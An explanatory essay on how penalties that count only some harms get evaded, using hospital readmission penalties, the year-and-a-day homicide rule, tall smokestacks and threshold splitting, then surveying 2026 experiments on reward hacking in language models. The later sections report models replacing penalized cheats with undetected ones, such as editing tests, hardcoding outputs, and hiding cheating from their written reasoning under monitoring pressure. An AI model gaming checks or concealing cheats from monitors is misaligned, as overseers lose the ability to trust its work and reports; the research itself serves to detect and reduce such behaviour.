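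Some evidence points to evasion on a smaller scale. Wright and colleagues cite a study in which hospitals that had escaped the penalty placed heart failure patients under observation more often just before the thirty-day cutoff than just after it. The program also still does not count emergency or observation visits, which made up 27% of returns to a Milwaukee hospital network within thirty days, according to Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues (2025) in *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*.

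### Did the program raise mortality?

A more serious worry is that hospitals turned away people who needed a bed. Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, studied 8.3 million hospitalizations in four periods, two before the program's announcement and two after. Among heart failure patients, the death rate within thirty days of discharge rose by 0.27 percentage points between the first two periods, by 0.49 after the announcement, and by another 0.52 after the penalties began. Deaths after pneumonia also rose faster than before, while deaths after heart attacks did not. Most of the extra deaths were among patients who had not been readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were refusing people.

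Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, used much of the same data and reached the opposite conclusion. They tested whether the trend in monthly death rates changed in April 2010 or October 2012. The trend in deaths after discharge did not change significantly at either date for any of the three conditions, and the rise among heart failure patients had begun in 2007. The trend in readmissions did change sharply in 2010.

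Part of the disagreement may come from where the count starts. Wadhera's team found a rise in deaths after discharge, but no significant increase linked to the penalties when they counted deaths within 45 days of admission. Khera and colleagues report that between 2006 and 2014, pneumonia deaths in the hospital fell from 5.3% to 4.0%, deaths in the thirty days after discharge rose from 7.6% to 8.6%, and the combined rate stayed at about 13.2%. Pneumonia patients were also going home sooner, so some deaths probably moved from the first count to the second. Such a shift can't explain heart failure, where the combined rate rose from 12.7% to 13.6%, but those patients were also getting sicker. The claim that the program caused deaths looks unproven, and the heart failure trend is evidence against it because it began before the program.

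### The year-and-a-day rule

For centuries, the year-and-a-day rule set a window for counting deaths as homicides. If a victim died more than a year and a day after an injury, the law presumed that the injury had not caused the death, and no evidence could overturn that presumption. The rule did not limit when prosecutors could bring a case, so a killer whose victim died within the window could face trial fifty years later.

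The Virginia State Crime Commission's *Year-and-a-Day-Rule* (2002) traces the rule to an English statute of 1278, which set a deadline for private murder suits. The deadline originally ran from the death, but by the eighteenth century it ran from the injury and applied to public prosecutions. The usual justification was that medieval medicine could not prove an old wound had killed someone. Juries also could not hear expert witnesses, and the rule spared some defendants at a time when every homicide carried the death penalty.

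Advances in medicine later undermined the rule. Doctors became better at establishing the cause of a death, and they learned to keep badly injured people alive past the deadline. Michigan's Supreme Court pointed out in 1982 that life support could force a choice between switching off the machines and letting the attacker escape a murder charge.

The majority opinion in Rogers v. Tennessee, which FindLaw publishes, describes such a case. Wilbert Rogers stabbed James Bowdery in the heart with a butcher knife on May 6, 1994. Bowdery's heart stopped during surgery, and the surgeons revived him, but he had lost his higher brain functions. He stayed in a coma until he died of a kidney infection on August 7, 1995, about fifteen months after the stabbing. The medical examiner testified, without dispute, that the stab wound had caused the death. Rogers had not planned a slow death; Bowdery died after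 the deadline because the surgeons had revived him.

A jury convicted Rogers of second-degree murder. Tennessee's Supreme Court then abolished the rule and applied the change to his case. Rogers argued that this was unfair because the rule had existed when he acted. In 2001 the US Supreme Court ruled against him 5–4. The majority held that courts may apply such a change to past acts unless it is "unexpected and indefensible" in light of earlier law. Most jurisdictions that had recently considered the rule had dropped it, and it had never determined the outcome of a murder prosecution in Tennessee.

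The *Law Reform (Year and a Day Rule) Act 1996* abolished the rule in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Prosecutors there need the Attorney General's consent if the injury came more than three years before the death, or if the defendant already has a conviction connected with the same events, such as one for the original assault. California kept a softer time limit. If the victim dies more than three years and a day after the injury, the law presumes that the killing was not criminal, but prosecutors can try to prove otherwise. In both systems, an old injury now leads to closer scrutiny instead of automatic acquittal. Prosecutors must still prove causation, which was the rule's original concern.

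### The cost of a longer window

The simplest remedy for late harm is to count for longer. *Validity and significance of 30‐day mortality rate as a quality indicator* examined seven kinds of cancer surgery in Japan. Counting for thirty days caught only 39% to 53% of the deaths that resulted from the surgery, while counting for 120 to 150 days caught at least 90%.

Over a longer period, though, more outcomes have other causes. HealthExec's *Why 30-day readmissions aren’t an accurate measure of quality* reports that Chin and colleagues found that differences between hospitals' readmission rates were largest on the first day after discharge and leveled off by day seven. After that, the differences seemed to depend largely on the patients' communities. The researchers recommended a window of five to seven days, so the best window for readmissions may be much shorter than the best one for surgical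 deaths.

A longer window may also give regulators little new information. Mittel, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied bypass surgery in New York and reported the result in their title, *Use of 90-day mortality does not change assessment of hospital quality*. A longer window could still discourage delay, since keeping a dying patient alive for ninety days is harder than for thirty. But every window has a cutoff, including the look-back periods that bankruptcy law applies to earlier payments. Lengthening the window also doesn't prevent relabeling. According to Physician's Weekly, more than a quarter of US hospitals would change penalty status if Medicare counted all the days that returning patients spend in acute care.

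In training, a longer window means longer episodes, which take more computing time and make it harder to tell which of many actions caused a harm. Concern about long detours is one reason designers may prefer to train with short horizons instead.

Designers could also discount benefits but not penalties. Late harm would then keep its full weight, and the optimizer would still prefer earlier benefits, but its plans would become inconsistent over time. Suppose an act brings 1,500 points immediately and does 1,000 points of harm. Seen from 100 steps away with γ = 0.99, the benefit is worth only 549 points, so the optimizer plans not to act. When it reaches that step, the benefit is worth the full 1,500 points, so it acts.

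### Charging for harm in advance

The other remedy is to estimate the harm an act will cause and penalize it at the time of the act. Neither discounting nor the end of an episode then reduces the penalty. If the plant's owners deducted 100 points per expected death, running hot would score 0, slow exposure −10, safe running 40, and the ventilation repair 59.5. The controller would therefore go ahead with the repair, which the 5,000-point penalty had blocked.

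All of this depends on the forecast. If the owners' model predicts 0.01 deaths from the solvent when the true figure is 1, slow exposure scores 89 and the controller chooses it. Search makes such errors more likely to matter, because a controller that can choose among a thousand solvents will tend to pick one whose danger the model underestimates. Impact measures that use an inaction rollout, a forecast of what happens if the agent does nothing further, similarly depend on prediction.

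Penalizing predicted harms in advance also penalizes harms that never happen, and a model that exaggerates small risks would block useful work. The owners could correct the penalty once they knew how many workers had died, but an optimizer that discounts future rewards would give a late correction little weight, just as it would a late penalty. With γ = 0.99, a correction 459 steps later would have to be about 100,800 points to matter as much as 1,000 points at the time of the act. No correction would be large enough if the episode had already ended.

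## Harm too small or too spread out to be counted

A penalty with no deadline can still miss a harm that occurs in small pieces, or a large harm spread over so many people that nobody can say who suffered it.

### Splitting a harm into pieces

Suppose the chemical plant has 100 kilograms of waste solvent, and dumping it in a river scores 50 points more than treating it. The owners' rule counts any release of 10 kilograms or more as a spill and deducts λ points for each spill. Dumping everything at once scores 50 − λ. The controller could instead make eleven releases of about 9.1 kilograms, none of which counts as a spill. If each extra release lowers the score by 2 points, this plan scores 50 − 20 = 30, whatever the size of λ.

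In general, let H be the total amount, T the size at which a release counts, and k the cost of each extra release. The smallest number of uncounted pieces is ⌊H/T⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. The extra releases therefore cost

c = k × ⌊H/T⌋.

As with any detour, splitting is worthwhile only when c is less than both λ and the 50 points that dumping saves. Here c is 20, so the controller never treats the waste, whatever the value of λ. It dumps the waste all at once if λ is below 20 and in eleven pieces if λ is above 20.

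The owners can raise c by lowering T. If the limit were 3.8 kilograms, the controller would need 27 releases and would lose 52 points on the extra ones, so treatment would be the better plan. But a lower limit also penalizes small leaks from ordinary work. And if software opens the valve and each extra release loses almost no points, no limit above zero will deter splitting.

Splitting a release sometimes reduces the harm. If damage grows with the square of a release's size, eleven equal releases do one eleventh of the damage of a single release of the same total amount, and the rule has worked. If damage is proportional to the amount, splitting changes only the count.

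The owners could count any releases that add up to 10 kilograms within thirty days as a spill. The controller then has to space its releases thirty days apart, with the last one 300 days after the first. If it loses 2 points for each month of storage, it loses 40 points over ten months of storage and ten extra releases, so it still gains 10 by dumping. At 4 points a month it would lose 60, so it treats the waste instead.

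If each company has a separate total under the rule, the controller can also hire eleven contractors to release one piece each on the same day. With two contractors, it needs six thirty-day periods. The number of companies times the number of periods has to be at least eleven, and the controller can choose the cheapest combination. A regulator could add up releases across companies only if it knew which ones were working together. Banking regulators face a similar problem, and US law makes it an offense to split cash transactions to avoid a reporting threshold. AI researcher Alexander Turner has examined a related problem in agents that divide their actions into very small steps.

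### Certain in total, uncertain in each case

Suppose 1 in 100 people develop a certain cancer anyway, and breathing the plant's solvent vapor raises that risk to 1.5 in 100. If 100,000 people breathe the vapor, about 1,500 develop the cancer instead of about 1,000. The plant caused about 500 cases, but no medical test can distinguish them from the others. For any one patient, the chance that the vapor caused the disease is 500/1,500, or one in three. A rule that counts only cases the plant "more likely than not" caused would count none of the 500.

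The relative risk, R, is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it, which is 1.5 here. If the exposure only ever adds cases, the probability that it caused a given case is

(R − 1) / R.

This is above one half only when R is above 2, meaning the exposure more than doubles the risk. An added risk of 0.9 in 100 would cause 900 cases without penalty. At 1.1 in 100, the rule would count all 2,100 cases, including the 1,000 that would have happened anyway.

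If the added risk is proportional to the dose, the plant can cause the same 500 cases by giving smaller doses to more people:

| People exposed | Added risk per person | Cases without exposure | Cases with exposure | Chance that exposure caused a given case | Typical random variation in cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 in 100 | 100 | 600 | 83% | 10 |
| 100,000 | 0.5 in 100 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 33% | 31 |
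| 1,000,000 | 0.05 in 100 | 10,000 | 10,500 | 5% | 99 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.005 in 100 | 100,000 | 100,500 | 0.5% | 315 |

Only the first row leads to a penalty. With 100,000 people, the 500 extra cases are about sixteen times the typical random variation, so a good study would find them but couldn't identify which patients they were. With ten million people, they are only 1.6 times the variation, and a study could easily miss them.

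The rule is also more lenient toward exposures that cause common diseases. If only 1 in 1,000 people developed the cancer without the exposure, the same added risk of 0.5 in 100 would make R equal to 6, and every case would count.

### The doubling test in court

Courts face this problem when people sue over illnesses they blame on a drug or chemical. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a handbook for US judges, distinguishes between general causation, whether a substance can cause a disease, and specific causation, whether it caused one person's disease. Epidemiology mainly addresses general causation, but the doubling test also uses it to settle specific causation by requiring a relative risk above 2.

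Defense lawyers quickly took up the test after the handbook's first edition appeared to endorse it in 1994, according to Tortini, a litigator's blog on injury law. The next year, a federal appeals court excluded expert testimony that the drug Bendectin, taken in pregnancy, had caused limb defects, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1995). A California federal court cited that decision in a 2004 breast implant case. In a passage Tortini quotes, the court reasoned that at a relative risk of 2.0, the exposure causes as many cases as everything else combined, so each case has a 50% chance of being due to the exposure.

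Some courts have not committed to the test. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* lists a 2001 New York decision that called for a relative risk above 2, but also a 2005 appeals decision that discussed the requirement without ruling on it.

One criticism raised in the handbook is that the formula can miss harm when an exposure brings a disease forward. Suppose everyone who would have fallen ill at 70 falls ill at 60 instead. The lifetime number of cases stays the same, so R is 1 and the formula gives a probability of zero, although the exposure harmed every patient. Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) replies that researchers can calculate relative risk within specific periods after first exposure. That would reveal the early cases, but the result would depend on the period, since R would be very high for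 people in their sixties and below 1 for older people.

Another problem is that R is an average. Suppose all 500 extra cancers occur among 20,000 people who are unusually sensitive to the vapor. If that group would have had 200 cases without the vapor, the chance that the vapor caused a given case is 500/700, or 71%, in that group and zero for everyone else. A court that used only the average of 33% would reject the strong claims along with the weak ones. The formula also undercounts the cancers caused if the exposure prevents others. With 700 caused and 200 prevented, R would still be 1.5, but the true probability would be 47%.

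The test follows from the ordinary standard of proof in civil cases. If courts awarded full damages at a relative risk of 1.5, the plant would pay for 1,500 cancers after causing 500. These decisions show how courts count harm, but they are not evidence that any company set its emissions to keep a risk below double.

### Tall smokestacks

American power companies spread their pollution more widely while meeting limits on local concentrations. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, the Environmental Protection Agency limited the concentration of pollutants such as sulfur dioxide in outdoor air. States had to meet the limits in each region, and monitors near the ground measured the concentrations. A power plant could lower the readings by emitting less or by building a taller smokestack. In *Sierra Club and Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1983), the federal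 appeals court for the D.C. Circuit found that many plants and other polluters had raised their stacks.

Taller stacks were much cheaper than cutting emissions. *Control of Ambient Sulfur Dioxide Concentrations with Tall Stacks and/or Intermittent Control Systems*, a 1970s chapter by Dunlap, gives an example from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company. TVA estimated that its Kingston plant, which had nine stacks of 250 or 300 feet, would have to cut emissions temporarily on 55 days a year to meet the limits, and that two 1,000-foot stacks would make these cuts unnecessary.

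Plants could also spread pollution over time by cutting output when the weather would trap smoke near the ground. TVA's Paradise plant in Kentucky began doing this in September 1969, when it also added a generating unit with an 800-foot stack. In the previous six years, its monitors had recorded eight daily sulfur dioxide readings above the later federal limit. They recorded none in the next four and a half years, even though the plant's generating capacity had risen by 82%. Dunlap notes that there were no data on possible violations away from the monitors.

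The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *Air Quality* (2011) that the country had only two stacks taller than 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985. The 1970 figure seems too low, so the increase was large but probably less than ninetyfold. Dunlap's account puts three such stacks at Paradise alone by late 1969, and GAO's own data imply that about forty stacks of at least 500 feet that were still in use in 2010 had opened before 1970.

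Clay, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Impacts of the Clean Air Act on the Power Sector from 1938-1994*, found that average stack height was already rising in the late 1960s, before the 1970 limits. They argue that power companies expected federal regulation after the 1963 Clean Air Act and designed new plants accordingly. Those plants were also less likely to be in counties with an air pollution monitor. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, link the taller stacks to concern about urban air in the 1960s. Neither GAO nor Clay and colleagues estimate how many stacks the 1970 limits caused. The limits clearly encouraged tall stacks, but they don't explain the whole increase.

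The effect of the stacks on people downwind is also uncertain. GAO reports that taller stacks generally carry pollution farther and give it more time to form ozone and fine particles. But the experts it consulted had trouble separating the effect of height from the effects of weather, total emissions, and the heat and speed of the smoke. Pollution certainly traveled, and the National Academies cite an estimate that about a third of the sulfur emitted in the eastern United States went out over the Atlantic or beyond and a sixth went to Canada. In *Downwind and Out*, Morehouse and Rubin (2026) calculate that half of coal plants' emissions leave the state within six hours. They also find that coal plants tended to be where the wind would carry pollution out of the county or state, while gas plants, which pollute less, did not.

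The limits also reduced some pollution at the source. Clay and colleagues report that power plants' sulfur oxide emissions fell from 15.4 million tons in 1970 to 13.6 million in 1974. So the 1970 law deterred some pollution and displaced some, in unknown proportions.

### The 1977 stack-height provision

The EPA at first approved state plans that relied on tall stacks. In 1974 a federal appeals court ruled that Georgia had to rely mainly on emission cuts, and in 1977 Congress added the provision in the US Code's *Stack heights* (2019). The provision doesn't limit how tall a stack can be, but a state setting a plant's emission limit must ignore any height beyond "good engineering practice", roughly the height that keeps turbulence around nearby buildings from pulling smoke to the ground. In GAO's example, if that height is 600 feet and the stack is 800 feet, the extra 200 feet earn no credit.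 The provision also denies credit for timing emissions to suit the weather.

The change removed the reward for extra height without requiring anyone to measure harm downwind. The D.C. Circuit, which had decided the Sierra Club case, found this odd. In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc., et al. v. Lee M. Thomas* (1988), the court pointed out that the law protects people downwind by not counting measures that do clean the local air, and that nothing in the law ties the restriction to the injuries that dispersion causes. A plant that met its emission limit could still send all its remaining pollution to another state.

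Disputes over the detailed regulations lasted until 1988, and companies kept building tall stacks. Of those in use in 2010, 101 had opened between 1978 and 1985, though companies must have planned some of them before the provision. Only 36 opened in the next 21 years, when companies were also building fewer coal plants.

At the end of 2010, 172 coal plants were using 284 stacks that were at least 500 feet tall. More than half of the boilers connected to them had no scrubber, the equipment that removes sulfur dioxide from smoke. But tall stacks were no longer a reliable sign of avoidance. Most of those that opened from 2007 to 2010 replaced older stacks, often because a new scrubber made the smoke cooler and wetter.

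### Penalizing the total

Another remedy is to penalize every unit of pollution instead of counting events above a threshold. If the chemical plant's owners subtracted 0.6 points per kilogram, the controller would lose 60 points by dumping the waste, however it divided it. Since dumping saves only 50 points, the controller would treat the waste. Splitting it over time or among contractors would only lower the score further, as long as the same penalty rate applied to every contractor.

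The Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990, applies this idea to sulfur dioxide from power plants. It limits total emissions and gives out tradable allowances, and a plant must hand in one allowance for each ton it emits. A taller stack doesn't reduce the number it needs. Even a plant with enough allowances has a reason to emit less, because it can sell the spare ones. Burtraw and Swift (1996) judged the program one of the most successful environmental programs of the previous decade. Legal Planet's *Taking A Data-Driven Tour of Air Pollution Law* (2022) reports that it cut emissions more cheaply than conventional regulation, though the savings were smaller than expected, partly because some plants bought expensive scrubbers when they had cheaper options.

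This kind of penalty requires reliable measurements of emissions from every source. Regulators don't have to trace the pollution to individual patients, but a company can still gain by using an unmonitored source or switching to a pollutant outside the program. A charge on total tons also doesn't depend on where the pollution lands, so emissions could concentrate in one neighborhood while the total falls. Legal Planet found limited evidence of such hot spots in emissions trading. Emissions fell by 20% under RECLAIM, a trading program in Southern California, compared with those of firms outside it. All groups benefited, but Black residents saw larger reductions than white residents, and Hispanic residents saw smaller ones.

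A penalty on expected harm can take location into account. For the solvent vapor, the penalty would be λ × 100,000 × 0.005, or 500λ, and could be calculated without identifying any patients. Counting each of the 1,500 cancers as one third of a case would give the same total, but only after people had fallen ill. For air pollution, a regulator would have to estimate where emissions go, how many people breathe them, and how much each dose raises the risk of disease. To estimate where emissions go, it would only have to predict where smoke from the actual stack would land, which EPA's air models already do using height, temperature, speed and weather. It wouldn't have to isolate the effect of stack height, which GAO's experts found so hard.

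The estimate of risk at low doses is harder to check. When ten million people each face an added risk of 1 in 20,000, researchers can't reliably detect the extra cases, so they extrapolate from people with higher exposures. The expected harm is still 500 cases if risk is proportional to dose, but zero if doses that small are harmless. In the second case, the penalty would discourage a plan that made the pollution safe by spreading it out.

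## What happens when trained language models are penalized for some violations

Researchers can train copies of one language model with and without a penalty, then check the answers for the cheating that the penalty covered and the cheating that it missed. Nobody can make a similar comparison for the 1970s air limits to see how many tall smokestacks they caused. Several groups ran the language model experiment in 2026, mostly with programming tasks, and their results depended heavily on how much of the cheating the penalty covered.

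### How a penalty enters training

In reinforcement learning, a language model answers the same question several times, and a program or another model gives each answer a reward. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each reward with the average for the group. Training then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. A penalty lowers the reward of any answer that a detector flags.

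Because the comparison is relative, a deduction from one answer also affects the others. Suppose a model attempts a hard programming problem four times. Two attempts cheat and earn 1 point each, and two are honest failures that earn 0. The average is 0.5, so each cheat is 0.5 above it. Now suppose a detector flags one of the cheats and a 2-point penalty lowers its reward to −1. The average falls to 0, which leaves the other cheat a full point above it. The penalty has doubled the push toward the cheat that the detector missed. (Some versions of GRPO also divide by the spread of the rewards, which makes the increase smaller.)

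This can happen only if the model tries the undetected cheat, since training reinforces only answers the model has produced. So it matters how often and in what ways a model cheats before the penalty begins.

### One detectable kind of cheating out of three

In the experiment by Ward and colleagues, unpenalized cheating rose from 1.6% to about 26% of attempts, whatever the size of the penalty. Their model, Qwen3-8B, played Countdown, a game in which the player combines a list of numbers with arithmetic to reach a target and must use each number once. The model received one file with the problem and another with a test, and it returned edited versions of both. It earned the full reward if its solution passed the test it had returned, so it could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the check on how often it used each number, or changing the problem to an easier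 one.

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on example answers that included a few cheats, so that it would explore cheating more consistently. After that it cheated on 4.7% of attempts. Always-passing tests accounted for 2.0% of all attempts, removed checks for 1.6%, easier problems for 0.8%, and other tricks for 0.4%. The detector caught every always-passing test and nothing else.

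The model learned to use always-passing tests on most attempts when there was no penalty, but with the penalty it never used them and removed the check instead. Total cheating still fell from more than half of attempts to about a quarter, so the displacement ratio was at most about one half. However, a developer who could detect only always-passing tests would have seen no cheating.

The model replaced the penalized cheat with the undetected one it already used most often. This fits the idea of a nearest unblocked strategy, except that "nearest" here seems to mean the most often tried, not necessarily the most similar.

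Ward and colleagues then gave the trained models programming problems from LeetCode, again with a test file that the models could edit. The unpenalized model returned always-passing tests in 19.2% of its answers and the penalized model in only 0.4%. But the penalized model wrote the expected outputs directly into the program in 28.8% of its answers, compared with 8.8% before reinforcement learning. Neither model could have practiced this cheat in Countdown. The unpenalized model used it in 31.2% of its answers, but the two trained models' rates each come from only three training runs, so the difference between them means little.

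The researchers saw the same pattern in six toy tasks with a much smaller model, SmolLM2-135M. In one task, a correct answer to a question about color earned 1 point, and each use of "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed" earned another 0.1. The detector recognized all of these words except "indeed". Without a penalty, the model often used both "actually" and "indeed". With a penalty, it consistently wrote "indeed", so "A banana is indeed yellow" earned 1.1 points with no deduction.

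Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks and detectors in which a penalty leads to undetected cheating. Their results show that this can happen in language models, but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

### Keeping the detector out of the reward

Their alternative, GRAFT, does not change the reward. It is a form of gradient routing, which controls which parts of a network learn from which examples. The researchers add two sets of new neurons to the model. When the detector flags an answer, training adjusts only one of the sets; otherwise it adjusts both. After training, the researchers delete the set that learned from the flagged answers.

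During training, the model used always-passing tests on up to 38% of attempts, since it still earned the full reward for them. After the researchers deleted the added neurons, it cheated in any form on 1.6% of attempts, less than the 4.7% it started with. In a version of the game where cheating was impossible, the share of problems it solved rose by roughly 16 percentage points. The detector was essential, because the model still cheated on about 22% of attempts when the researchers added and deleted the same neurons without it.

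One likely reason for the success in Countdown is that a model already using a detected cheat gains nothing by switching to an undetected one if both earn 1 point. This can't be the whole explanation, because in some of the toy tasks the model used undetected cheats throughout training and the deletion suppressed those too. Ward and colleagues have only weak evidence about why.

A model trained with GRAFT often does worse at the intended task than one trained with a penalty. In one version of a sorting task, the model cheated on every attempt, so it never practiced honest sorting and couldn't learn it. A penalty worked slightly better there because it made honest sorting worth trying. Developers with several detectors could use some for penalties and others for routing.

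### Training on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for the language model of that name, estimates what happens when training puts pressure on this reasoning, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Its estimates come from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

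During training, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of cheats that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning made the model mention cheating less.

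If these figures all describe the same cheats, then roughly 89 of every 100 cheats at the start were open and 11 were silent. By the end, there were 126 cheats for every 100 at the start, of which about 80 were open and 46 silent. Open cheats fell by 9 and silent ones rose by 35, a displacement ratio of about 4. The pressure on the reasoning may not have caused the whole rise, since models often cheat more as training continues anyway. But a model can clearly mention its shortcuts less often without taking fewer of them.

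Reasoning can become misleading in other ways too. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduces an earlier Anthropic study with open models. For the reproduction, the researchers added a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as a model's output drifts from what it would have written before training. The model learned to cheat, but its reasoning described an effort to solve the problem, perhaps because honest-sounding reasoning was closer to how it wrote before training.

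Instructions that forbade cheating had a similar effect. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), researchers told four models about three ways to cheat and varied whether the instructions requested or prohibited them. Prohibitions delayed and reduced cheating during training but didn't prevent it, and the models' reasoning often hid or disguised it. In one case, a model recognized the tricks as cheating but described its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating.

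### Penalties that covered every known cheat

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the game that Ward and colleagues later used, and its penalties worked better than theirs. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, when trained without a penalty, cheated on 96% of problems in the final evaluation. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues then deducted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 points from the 1 point that a cheat earned. All three penalties held cheating below 20%, with the larger ones working better, and the model kept improving at the real game.

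Even with the largest of these penalties, 0.75, a cheat earned 0.25 points, which is more than an honest failure earned but less than the full point for an honest solution. If the model has a chance s of solving a problem honestly, an honest attempt earns s points on average, and a cheat earns 1 − p, where p is the penalty. The honest attempt earns more on average when s is above 1 − p, which for a penalty of 0.75 means a chance above one in four.

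These penalties depended on catching every cheat. That was possible because a model can cheat in this game only by changing parts of the files that it has no reason to touch, which a simple comparison with the originals reveals. The penalties also reduced cheating on other programming tasks. Among solutions that passed the visible tests on the HumanEval benchmark, the share that cheated fell from 38% without a penalty to 15% with one. On LeetCode problems it fell from 14% to 3%. Most of the cheating there consisted of writing expected answers into the program, the same trick that Ward's narrower penalty left almost unchanged. The studies used different models and measures of cheating, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that penalizing every kind of cheating a model knows can teach it something more general than penalizing one kind.

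Khalifa and colleagues got an even better result without any penalty. About 1.2% of the 15,599 example answers they used before reinforcement learning contained cheats that the model writing them had come up with on its own. When the researchers removed those roughly 190 examples, cheating stayed near zero throughout later training and the model solved about 78% of problems honestly. This method requires a reliable way to check the examples, but only once. Telling the model not to alter the tests also reduced cheating, but it badly damaged honest performance, and under the stricter wording the model stopped solving any problems.

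### Stronger and weaker detectors

The detector in *HACKTRACE* reads the internal states of the model as it writes code, and a large penalty based on it nearly eliminated cheating. The researchers also tested smaller penalties. In the runs below, some of the training problems had faulty tests that only a cheat could pass:

| Penalty weight λ | Cheats among passing solutions | Honest passes among all attempts |
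|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

On a problem with a faulty test, an honest attempt earns 0 and a cheat detected with certainty earns 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty weight, so the cheat has no advantage once λ reaches 1. Most of the drop in cheating comes between λ = 0.5 and λ = 1, and with longer training at λ = 1, cheating fell to zero. Many of the honest passes were still wrong, but the share of attempts that were honest and also passed hidden tests rose from 5.8% with no penalty to 15.6% at λ = 10. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, responded similarly, with cheating falling from 95.9% of its passing solutions to 4.0%.

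A detector that read only the text of the solutions did much worse as a penalty. At first, it scored a cheat above an honest solution 96% of the time. After 240 training steps it did so only 14% of the time, far worse than guessing, and cheats made up 46% of passing solutions in training. The detector that read internal states, which was not used in that run's reward, still flagged 96% of the cheats. This is a good reason to keep one detector out of the reward, so that developers can use it to check whether the penalty is still working.

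The strong detector needed broad training data. The researchers trained it on 133,009 labeled attempts, including 26,329 with cheating, and labeled both failed and successful cheats. When they left test tampering out of the training data, the detector scored it above an honest solution only 76% to 82% of the time. Cheating was rare unless the instructions permitted it, as they did in these experiments, so the cheating rates are weak evidence of how often models cheat in normal use.

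### Adding penalties during training

Nobody can list in advance every bad habit a model might develop when writing counseling answers or fiction. Dynalize, the method in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, therefore starts with an empty list of penalties. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers and their scores, and it may add one penalty for a habit that the reward model seems to reward. A smaller model checks every answer against the current list, and each match deducts half a point. Dynalize removes a penalty once none of the sampled answers trigger it.

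Many of the habits were trivial in a single answer but tiresome when repeated. Without penalties, about 60% of the counseling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". By the end of training, over 90% of the unpenalized counseling replies had at least one of the 20 habits Dynalize had found, and the average reply had more than four. With Dynalize, the average was below two. Common habits persisted at low rates, while rarer ones disappeared within a few steps.

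The penalized models also scored higher on outside benchmarks of quality. In counseling, the penalized model scored 3.84 near the end of training and the unpenalized one 3.39. In creative writing, the scores were 60.8 and 56.0. The penalized models earned lower scores from the reward model itself, so the penalty traded some reward for better answers.

The researchers saw substitution when they instead retrained the reward model, the remedy that had failed to prevent reward hacking. After they added about 15,000 pairs of answers illustrating the known bad habits, the next counseling model developed mostly different ones.

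Dynalize requires a judge for every answer, and it adds a penalty to the list only if the behavior appears in answers to at least two of the sixteen prompts sampled at that step. This makes it better suited to verbal tics than to a serious violation that occurs once in ten thousand answers.

### Penalizing actions and rewarding results

*RLVP: Penalize the Path, Reward the Outcome* (Li and Shi, 2026) considers agents that make phone calls or run commands for people. Such an agent might settle a billing dispute faster by calling outside business hours or skipping a required identity check. A reward for settling the dispute can't discourage these shortcuts, so Li and Shi add a program that checks each action against fixed rules and penalizes any action that breaks one.

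The method was tested on TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out with real shell commands. Over five training runs, harmful commands fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per task. The small model succeeded at about 10% of tasks with the penalty and 12% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. The penalized agent remained active, issuing about thirteen productive commands per task, compared with four for the unpenalized one.

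However, a penalty can easily make an agent passive. GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing from a hard task when every attempt fails and earns the same reward. A penalty can make the rewards differ, but the easiest way for the agent to avoid it is to do nothing. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. When they trained agents with a penalty and no reward for results, success fell to zero in every run.

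Li and Shi's design rules mostly aim to avoid this trap. Designers should penalize specific actions that a program can check, and never a lack of progress. The reward for results should remain the agent's main incentive. Each penalty should come with a small credit for the correct alternative, such as doing the identity check. The agent also has to try that alternative early in training, so they supply a few scripted demonstrations. They advise against using a learned judge to decide whether an action complies, because an agent can learn to exploit the judge.

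For the TerminalBench result, Li and Shi wrote a rule by hand for each kind of destructive command they had thought of, and they regard discovering such rules automatically as an open problem. They also measured harm by counting the commands that the environment could flag, so the drop from 3.71 to 0.66 doesn't show whether the agent did other damage instead. Rewarding correct steps can also fail to achieve its purpose. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes agents that follow a required procedure without making real use of it, for example by calling a search tool and then guessing the answer.

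### The missing evidence on long routes

In most of these experiments, the model switches from one quick cheat to another. In Countdown, it finishes its cheat in a single answer. The coding tasks in HACKTRACE allow at most three turns. Khalifa and colleagues say their game doesn't capture cheating spread over a long interaction. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* similarly criticizes evaluations in general, which tend to use short tasks although real agents work through many steps.

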